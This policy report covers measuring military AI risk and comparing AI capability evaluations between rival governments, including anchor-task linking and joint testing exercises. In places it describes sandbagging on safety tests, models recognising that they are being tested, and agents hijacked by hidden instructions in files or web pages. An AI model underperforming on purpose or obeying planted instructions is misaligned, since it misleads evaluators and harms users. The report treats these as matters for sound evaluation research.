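An AI model can also influence the use of force by sorting intelligence, proposing targets or recommending a plan. Such a system usually falls outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision. Under the looser reading of paragraph 25, however, it could count as a component if its output went straight to an autonomous weapon. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the separate UN forum that now covers the wider military uses of AI.

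For weapons integration, the most useful thing to measure is probably how much time people have to think. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that US forces, which used AI to analyse potential targets, struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. To find out, a military could log how many minutes each reviewer had, along with how often reviewers rejected the system's suggestion.

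A low rejection rate would still be ambiguous. If officers approve 98 of 100 recommendations, the model may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. Testers could tell which is true by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, argues in his reply to Sisson that governments must be able to demonstrate that human control is real, because in many systems the human gives only formal approval and has little opportunity to intervene.

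Researchers also test models in simulated crises. In a King's College London study, summarised by AI Frontiers, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. This is a good reason not to let these models command anything, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model advises a person, because the models made the decisions themselves. A different scenario or set of options could also have produced a different rate.

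A better test would resemble an uplift trial. Teams of officers would face the same fictional crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and testers would compare how often each group escalated. Two governments could run it with the same scenario and scoring rule. But the officers would know that no lives were at stake, and the model might detect that it was being tested. Sun adds that scenarios are always incomplete because nobody can foresee every plausible crisis. He suggests that militaries also log real cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what they expected, such as when a drone misidentifies a target. If governments were willing to share these logs, they would provide evidence unavailable from any simulation.

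### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. The United States and China jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that this does little to address the more realistic danger. An AI model could report missiles that don't exist, and a human with full control over the decision could believe it.

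A military could measure some of the danger by feeding an AI-assisted warning system recorded and simulated sensor data, then counting how often it reports a false attack or misses a real one. It could repeat the test with damaged sensors or data an attacker has tampered with. It could also check whether operators can switch the AI off and carry on without it, and how much time they have left to verify a warning.

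Nobody can measure how a particular leader will behave when the warning seems real. There is also no data on how to fight a nuclear war, so a model that recommends responses can't be trained or tested on a record of good and bad decisions. Each country can test only its own system, but some of the worst outcomes could come from two systems reacting to each other. AI Frontiers predicts that opposing military AIs will first meet in a live crisis, because no country will reveal beforehand what its systems can do.

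### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose a limit on the outcome. States would agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, then set a measurable objective, such as keeping the probability of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could choose how to meet that objective.

The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. American regulators once mainly prescribed particular safety features. By 1986 they had also set a benchmark for results, that reactor accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Saltini and Pan illustrate this kind of rule with the regulator's own example, that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or automatically.

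To estimate the probability of a launch, analysts would draw an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as an AI model inventing a threat, and branches at each safeguard that might catch the mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a false threat appears once a year. Backup systems miss one in 1,000, operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of those that reach them. The annual probability of a launch is then:

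1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000,000

This one kind of error would use up the entire allowance, because the ceiling applies to the total for all of them.

The multiplication also assumes that the figure for each safeguard still holds after the earlier ones have failed, which AI could easily undermine. If the operators check the warning on a screen that draws on the same faulty model, they might miss half the false threats that get past the backups, instead of one in 100. The probability then rises to 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times the ceiling. If the leaders' briefing also comes from that model and they act on half of the warnings that reach them, it rises to 1 in 4,000. No component has become less reliable in a way that testing it alone would detect.

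The historical record is too short to show which figure is right. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the roughly 80 years that nuclear weapons have existed. By a standard statistical rule, 80 years without an event show with 95% confidence only that the annual probability is below about 1 in 27. Showing that it is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch, with no changes to the system.

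Testing the safeguards separately helps, but some can't be tested enough. Showing that software misses fewer than one false threat in 1,000 takes about 3,000 simulated threats without a miss, which is feasible. The equivalent test for operators takes about 300 drills without a mistake, and the crews would have to believe that each alarm was real. No government could run even a few such drills on its head of state.

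Analysts would also leave things out of the tree. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had got into the live system, a possibility an analyst could easily overlook. Nuclear power shows how far off such estimates could be. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, caused large releases. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American benchmark. Neither accident happened in the United States, so the comparison is crude, but reactor engineers at least have a record to check their models against.

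Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of military crisis involving AI, and Sun thinks it can't be calculated for lack of data. Saltini and Pan also accept that it may be impossible to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

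Although the ceiling looks unworkable as a treaty limit, each government could still use the event tree to find safeguards that depend on the same model or data. The two governments could also adopt a relative rule, under which adding AI must not increase false alarms or missed attacks in a fixed set of simulated warnings. Testing compliance with this rule would take thousands of trials, whereas testing compliance with the ceiling would take millions of years. Passing the test wouldn't show that the original system was safe, and a state could still cheat by testing one system and using another.

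### The case that people are the greater danger

AI Frontiers argues that research on machines launching nuclear weapons focuses on the wrong problem. Political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, won't give up their most important decision. Their armed forces don't seem to want them to either. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Militaries want AI to find moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance.

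On this view, AI makes nuclear war more likely by changing the conditions under which people make decisions. An arms race makes governments feel less secure. Deepfakes and overconfidence in new weapons lead them to misjudge each other. Missiles that are harder to detect leave them less time to decide.

This argument about delegation is persuasive, but it doesn't remove the problem that Saltini and Pan describe. A leader who would never hand over the decision can still make it because of a false warning, and the commentary accepts that military AI systems make errors. The two positions are closer than they look, since both concern a person who makes a terrible decision with bad information or too little time.

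They differ more on what to measure. AI Frontiers doubts that a benchmark score can be translated into battlefield performance, and gives more weight to how long leaders have to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Traditionally they had roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to get closer before sensors detect them, can cut this to less than ten. A government could therefore keep AI out of its own nuclear command and still lose most of its decision time because its rival's missiles use AI.

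## Can scores from different tests be put on one scale?

AI benchmark scores have no common unit, so two governments can't compare them directly, as they could compare how many seconds a weapon takes to stand down. A model that solves 40% of a hard American test may be more capable than one that solves 70% of an easy Chinese test. Rival states also have good reasons to keep their tests secret, so they need a way to convert scores from one test to another without sharing the tasks. Exam boards already have such a method, because pupils who sit different papers need comparable marks.

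### Rating models and tasks together

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that can estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which AI models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest AI models solve gets a high difficulty rating, and an AI model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability rating. A computer adjusts all the ratings together until they fit the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible.

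CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

A model rated 1200 that attempts a task rated 1000 has odds of success of 10^0.5, or 3.16 to 1, which is a 76% chance. When the two ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

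This version assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and found that it failed on all eight. Within each benchmark, some tasks separated models about ten times as sharply as others. This may matter little for ranking models. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found that ratings from a simple version and a richer one correlated at 0.995 on a coding benchmark. But a red line depends on a model's distance from a fixed point as well as its rank, so states should test the assumption on their own tasks first.

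The ratings also have no natural zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They point out that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they had to choose one benchmark as the zero point. If two states each built a scale from their own tests, nobody could compare their numbers without a link between the scales.

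### Linking two secret tests

Anchor tasks, which both states include in their tests, can link the two sets of scores. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, State A and State B share three tasks and keep the rest secret.

| Anchor task | State A's rating | State B's rating | Difference | State B's rating after a leak | Difference after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 400 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
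| Second | 1100 | 600 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Third | 1300 | 800 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Average | | | **500** | | **600** |

All three tasks are rated 500 points lower on State B's scale, so a red line at 1200 on State A's scale becomes 700 on State B's. If State B had instead rated the tasks 400, 500 and 600, each of its points would equal two of State A's, and the states would have to stretch the scale as well as shift it.

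Now suppose the third task has leaked into the training data of the models that State B tests. The task then looks 300 points easier to State B, which raises the average difference to 600 and lowers the line to 600. This 100-point error changes the odds of success at the line by a factor of 1.8. State B would restrict models that the two governments had meant to allow.

An error in the other direction is more worrying. If State B's models did unusually badly on the third task, making it look 300 points harder, the line would rise to 800 and more of State B's models would pass. State B could cause this by training its models to fail the anchors or by testing them carelessly. Using the median difference instead of the average would keep the line at 700 whichever direction the error ran. Adding anchors also helps, because with ten of them a 300-point error on one task moves the average by only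 30 points.

But extra anchors strengthen the link only if they work the same way for both states' models. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of research on questions on which equally able groups perform differently, warns that unsuitable anchors can distort the common scale. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) treats errors that all go in the same direction as the worst case, because they don't cancel out. Leaks cause errors of this kind, since they only make tasks easier.

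The states could look for bad anchors in two ways. *GIM* (2026) compares models' ability on public questions with their ability on private ones, which can reveal a leak. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for models that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. In experiments where a prompt told models to be extra cautious on part of a safety test, this method caught at least 80% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. The method would be much less useful against a model that held back evenly on everything.

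The states could also link their tests without sharing any tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that test-takers can serve as anchors just as well as questions can. Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks this way, through models tested on several of them, even though they had results for fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Each state could download the same open-weight models, run them on its own secret test and publish only the ratings. If State A rated a model at 900 and State B rated it at 400, the shift would again be 500.

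This looks like the better option for biology, where the questions are sensitive. Its main weakness is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the link would be least reliable at the top of the scale, where governments are most likely to draw a red line.

Either method also needs enough models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that some widely used tools can give unreliable rankings and task ratings when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed. Bulut cites their warning that 30 models are too few to estimate task ratings well, and CAISI's overall scale is based on 35. CAISI's simple version helps because it has less to estimate, but linking by anchor tasks still depends on the task ratings, so the states should publish a margin of error for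 every anchor.

### What a small sample can show

A common scale cannot be more precise than the results that go into it. Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits on 41 flaws, but this only rules out true success rates above about 7% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 7% rate would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. One takeover in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.3% to 45%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap. Two equally able models would show a gap at least this wide by chance about 6% of the time.

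The usual formula for error bars fails with samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the error bars shrink to zero when a model fails every task, which wrongly implies that it could never succeed. The ranges above come from an exact method, which avoids this problem but tends to give wider ranges than necessary. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives about 2% to 40% for one success in ten. An agreement would have to name the method, because the choice could decide whether a model counts as crossing a line.

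All these figures assume that the tasks or attempts are similar and independent, like repeated tosses of the same coin. ExploitBench fits this assumption poorly because all 41 flaws are in the same component of the same browser, so a model that lacks one technique may fail many of them together. If the 41 tasks provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper limit on Kimi K3's success rate would rise from 7% to 26%. Ten attempts on "The Last Ones" are probably closer to independent, but they all target one network, so they reveal little about how the model would do on another. Item response theory makes a similar assumption, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that some AI benchmarks may violate it.

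In cyber, governments can afford larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that a model takes over a particular range less than 5% of the time, testers need to see it fail 59 times in a row. UK AISI estimated a cost of $46 per run for GLM-5.2, and 59 runs at that price would cost less than $3,000.

### How much the set-up changes a score

The token budget can matter as much as the choice of model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On CAISI's scale, that change equals about 360 points, nearly as much as the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also let the best models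 reliably complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 14 hours, up from roughly 2.

Scores in subjects other than cyber respond differently to extra inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in these subjects, with much more compute than published evaluations typically use.

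| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

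The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. HealthBench barely moved even though its budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models. Letting models submit more than one answer added another 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 if they didn't.

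Some evidence suggests that these choices matter less. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which members of the International Network ran two unnamed models on cyber puzzles. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, and neither did rewording the prompt. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models usually worked around this, though token use on one set of puzzles rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A setting that makes answers more random did lower one model's score.

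These results may be consistent with UK AISI's, because UK AISI found that models released since November 2025 make much better use of large budgets, and the joint exercise probably used older models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the gains from larger budgets shrink and eventually level off in every release period it covers. Two states could therefore agree to keep raising the budget until a model's score stops improving, and to publish the scores at every budget. A single fixed budget would gradually become too small as models improved.

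A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and prompts and controls how often it can retry. Bulut compared models and scaffolds on a coding benchmark, using runs where different models shared scaffolds. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the pairing of the two for the rest. These shares are rough because there were only ten models and ten scaffolds. One company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. A standard scaffold could therefore favour one country's models by accident. It would be fairer to test each model with several scaffolds, including its developer's own, and count the best result.

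Prompts can also affect scores. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A drop of that size matters more near the top of a test, where a fall from 97% to 90% equals about 220 points on CAISI's scale, compared with about 50 points for a fall from 57% to 50%.

The evidence on language is weaker. Seah and colleagues tested whether two models acted safely in nine languages when given tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information. Pass rates ranged from 33% to 57% for one model and from 14% to 35% for the other. The first model did better in English than in the other languages, but the second did not do so consistently. These figures measure safe behaviour rather than capability, and some failures came from faulty translation of the tools. AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15% to 41% of cases, depending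 on judge and language. The AI judges were generally more lenient, but stricter in Mandarin. If the United States and China used translated anchors, they should check that both versions are equally hard before treating them as the same task.

### False alarms and misses

A government deciding whether a model has crossed a line can mistakenly restrict a model that is below it (a false alarm) or clear one that is above it (a miss). Every score has a margin of error, so a stricter rule reduces misses but causes more false alarms. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) finds that, for industrial processes, this trade-off is sharpest near the threshold.

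Manufacturers deal with the same problem when they inspect products. An international guide from ISO/IEC (2012) describes how inspectors can choose a pass mark that balances the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a rule that works for AI models too. Let p be the probability that a model is above the line. Clearing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The government should therefore clear the model only if:

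p ≤ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government should clear a model only when p is 10% or less. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%.

CAISI rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 in May 2026, with a margin of 27 points. Suppose two governments had set a line at 1030. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model's true ability exceeds the line is about 1.2%. A government that accepts up to a 10% chance would clear the model, and one that accepts up to 1% would restrict it, even though they agree on the score, the margin and the line.

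Rival states would therefore have to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. This is hard because a false alarm about a Chinese model mainly hurts a Chinese company, while a miss could hurt people anywhere. The states should apply the same ratio to every country's models and, as with the red line, set it before anyone runs a test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends setting thresholds before testing.

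The rule also rewards careful testing. Under the 10% limit, a model with a margin of 27 points can pass if its score is at least 18 points below the line. A model tested on few tasks might have a margin of 100 points, and its score would need to be about 65 points below the line.

### Does one number hide too much?

The main objection to a common scale is that models are good at different things. On CAISI's overall scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 199 points below Opus 4.6, yet it scored slightly higher on all three mathematics benchmarks. It did much worse on cyber puzzles, solving 32% of them, while Opus 4.6 solved 46%. A red line on the overall scale could miss a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

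The choice of benchmarks also affects the rating. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which weight five subjects equally, the gap was eight months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible, but a rival could still object to the choice of subjects.

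Statistical studies partly support the objection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models across eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Those benchmarks mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully, so they provide little evidence about dangerous skills. Capabilities seem to fit a single scale better. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single rating, and these ratings explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

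The best reply is to use a separate scale for each dangerous skill. CAISI already does this for cyber, and the results differ from its overall ratings. GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 overall, but in cyber it is similar to Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2. Even a cyber scale may be too broad for a red line. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference that chance could explain. On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

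Narrower scales take more work, because each one needs its own anchors and enough tasks to keep the margin of error small. That work is worthwhile for a red line, because the line is meant to stop a particular kind of harm. An overall scale is still useful for following trends and choosing which models to test more closely.

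## What have governments learned from testing AI models together?

Governments that test AI models together have so far learned more about their tests than about the models. Ten of them belong to the International Network, which has run three joint exercises and written its first common guidance. China isn't a member, but American and Chinese institutions test each other's models, sometimes with the same software and tasks, and each publishes its own conclusions.

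### Ten members and a change of name

The Network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the main lesson from the earlier exercises is that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

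At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus on measurement to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a more political account, saying that CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China would have trouble joining on those terms and could easily dismiss the Network's guidance as one side's rules.

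UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego meeting. Members agree that evaluators should state their objective before they test, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They don't agree on whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", which is much the same as a threat model. Tests that only compare general performance don't need one, but a capability threshold does. Ten friendly governments have therefore yet to settle an early step in the chain from a harm to a response.

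### The third exercise

The July 2025 exercise is the largest so far. It tested agents, which are AI models that plan their own steps and use tools. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the main aim was to improve test methods, not to rank models. The participants kept the models' names secret. The United States isn't on the list of participants, although the cyber team used a version of the Cybench puzzles from CAISI, a US government body.

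Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A large closed model and a smaller open-weight model each attempted 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked them. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

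The agents behaved safely much less often than the chatbots in the previous exercise. The agents' best result for any language was about 57%, whereas the chatbots had reached 99% in some categories. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The Farsi results are more useful for anyone setting a threshold. Seah and colleagues report that when the models went along with a harmful request, they often finished the task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The Canadian team found that this was because the models were worse at using the tools in Farsi, not because they were more careful. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A state that tested only in its own language could mistake a model's poor tool use for caution.

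### What went wrong when teams matched their methods

Translation caused some of the trouble. Each language version had 132 simulated tools, and translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, which made the tool fail. Even in English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the innocent tasks. One simulated search tool didn't accept the real website's commands, so agents that used them got stuck.

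The teams also disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether it is harmful to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. When an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human markers counted it as a failure, but some of the AI judges did not. Some markers forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others more readily set unclear cases aside. France's team gives the closed model's English pass rate as 60% and Canada's gives it as 57.1%, possibly because one of them left out the unclear cases.

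The United Kingdom led the cyber strand. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They agreed on a common set-up with ten attempts per puzzle, then each changed one setting at a time. Other members helped read the transcripts.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode puzzles solved | 67.5% | 56.5% |
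| Cybench puzzles solved | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Failed Intercode attempts with signs of a fault in the test environment | 13% | 40% |
| Failed attempts in which the model gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that used up all their tokens | 81% | 19% |

The third row is the most worrying because it implies that faults affected roughly 17% of Model F's attempts on Intercode, but only 4% of Model E's. Model E scored 11 percentage points higher, so the faults could in principle explain its entire lead. Seah and colleagues point out that the affected puzzles were still solvable and that a better model would probably have found a way round the faults. Even so, nobody can tell from the scores how much of Model E's lead is real.

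Some faults were trivial. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Both models failed another puzzle every time, probably because the test computer couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. An automated scan of the transcripts found internet problems in nearly all of the 40 or so puzzles that the models usually failed, but in very few of those they usually solved, so some puzzles may have seemed hard because they were broken.

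This matters for anchor tasks because if one state repaired a faulty anchor and the other didn't, the conversion between their scales would be wrong. Both sides would have to check that every anchor can be solved in both test environments.

The last two rows of the table show that Models E and F failed for different reasons. Model F tended to stop early. Model E kept going, but in 55% of its attempts it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. This repetition helps explain why doubling the token budget did so little for Model E.

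Repeated attempts mattered more, because the models often solved a puzzle on one attempt and failed it on another. This happened with 49% of the Intercode puzzles for Model E and 57% for Model F. Testers who ran each puzzle only once would have got different lists of solved puzzles. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough for tests of this kind.

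The conclusions also contain a mistake. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse when its answers were more random, but the list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. This doesn't change the advice, which is to try several settings on each model first. But nine cooperating participants missed the mix-up, so two rivals should exchange their full records as well as their conclusions.

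### What the common guidance settles

The Network completed its first guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests that CAISI had released as a draft for public comment. It takes three principles from the American document: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

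The most useful advice is that, to keep results comparable, testers should always score answers in the same way but needn't give every model the same prompt. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works well for one model but poorly for another isn't a fair test. Under this approach, American and Chinese testers could adapt their prompts to each model, as long as they scored the answers in the same way.

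The International Network also tells testers to:

- record the exact model version, who hosted it, every setting and whether safeguards were on;
- keep complete logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's decisions;
- compare AI judges with human ones on a sample of answers;
- look for cheating, and for signs that the model knew it was being tested;
- check that their copy of the model works properly, for instance by comparing its scores with published ones.

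The guidance also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for adjusting and keep 20–30% for the final test, though it says the number of questions matters more than the percentage. This split is sensible for a large benchmark, but with ExploitBench's 41 flaws, the final score would rest on only about eight to twelve of them. For a red line, testers would do better to adjust their prompts on a separate set of similar tasks and keep all the real ones for the final test.

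The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous capabilities. It covers questions that a program or an AI judge can mark, such as a written virology test. It doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, assessments by specialists or studies of human uplift, though it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. This excludes cyber ranges and laboratory trials. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it sets no score at which a model counts as dangerous.

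Some members have published papers on the open questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result, but the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive biological and cyber data. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications because those are what people use. France's paper comes closest to addressing thresholds. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises testers with few resources to ask first what decision a result will inform and which results would change the next step. The Network plans to work on agents next.

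### American tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Four of these evaluations show how CAISI's methods have developed. The table lists each model's score on a set of cyber puzzles, next to the best score CAISI reported for an American model on the same set.

| Model | CAISI's assessment | Performance benchmarks | Cyber puzzles | Best US score | Tests fixed in advance |
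|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 13 | Cybench, 40% | 73.5% | Not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 | Cybench, 40% | 73.5% | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 | CTF-Archive, 32% | 71% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 | CTF-Archive, 39% | 70.5% | Not stated |

CAISI replaced its cyber tests within a year. It stopped using Cybench for new models, introduced a harder set of 285 puzzles, and added ExploitBench for GLM-5.2, so the percentages in the upper half of the table can't be compared with those in the lower half. CAISI connects old and new results through its common scale, which also includes scores from the older benchmarks.

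The table also leaves out subjects in which Chinese models do well. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics competition, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8%. The large gaps were in cyber and software work.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind the best American models than DeepSeek's figures did, but the two sides don't seem to disagree about how to run a test. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Their assessments differed because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%.

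GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

Private tests are better at revealing whether a model has merely learned the public ones, but the other side can't check them. DeepSeek could fairly reply that it doesn't know what is in PortBench or whether the test suits American models. Fixing the list of tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, doesn't answer that objection.

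Outside testers often have no developer's figure to compare with their own. Z.ai published no results on cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over an agent. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Many of the releases were probably small or old models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, and the companies may have run tests privately.

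How Washington presents its test results may matter as much as the results themselves. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The release also compares how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. That may be a legitimate concern for an American buyer, but it is unrelated to dangerous capabilities, and including it makes the cyber scores easier for Beijing to dismiss.

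The findings are mixed. In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2 did much better, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build exploits when the request wasn't framed as malicious.

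CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, and AISI independently reached the same conclusion with its own narrow tests. The exact scores are less stable. CAISI's assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, later the same month, puts GLM-5.2 at 24%. The model would have crossed a red line set at 23% in the second report but not in the first.

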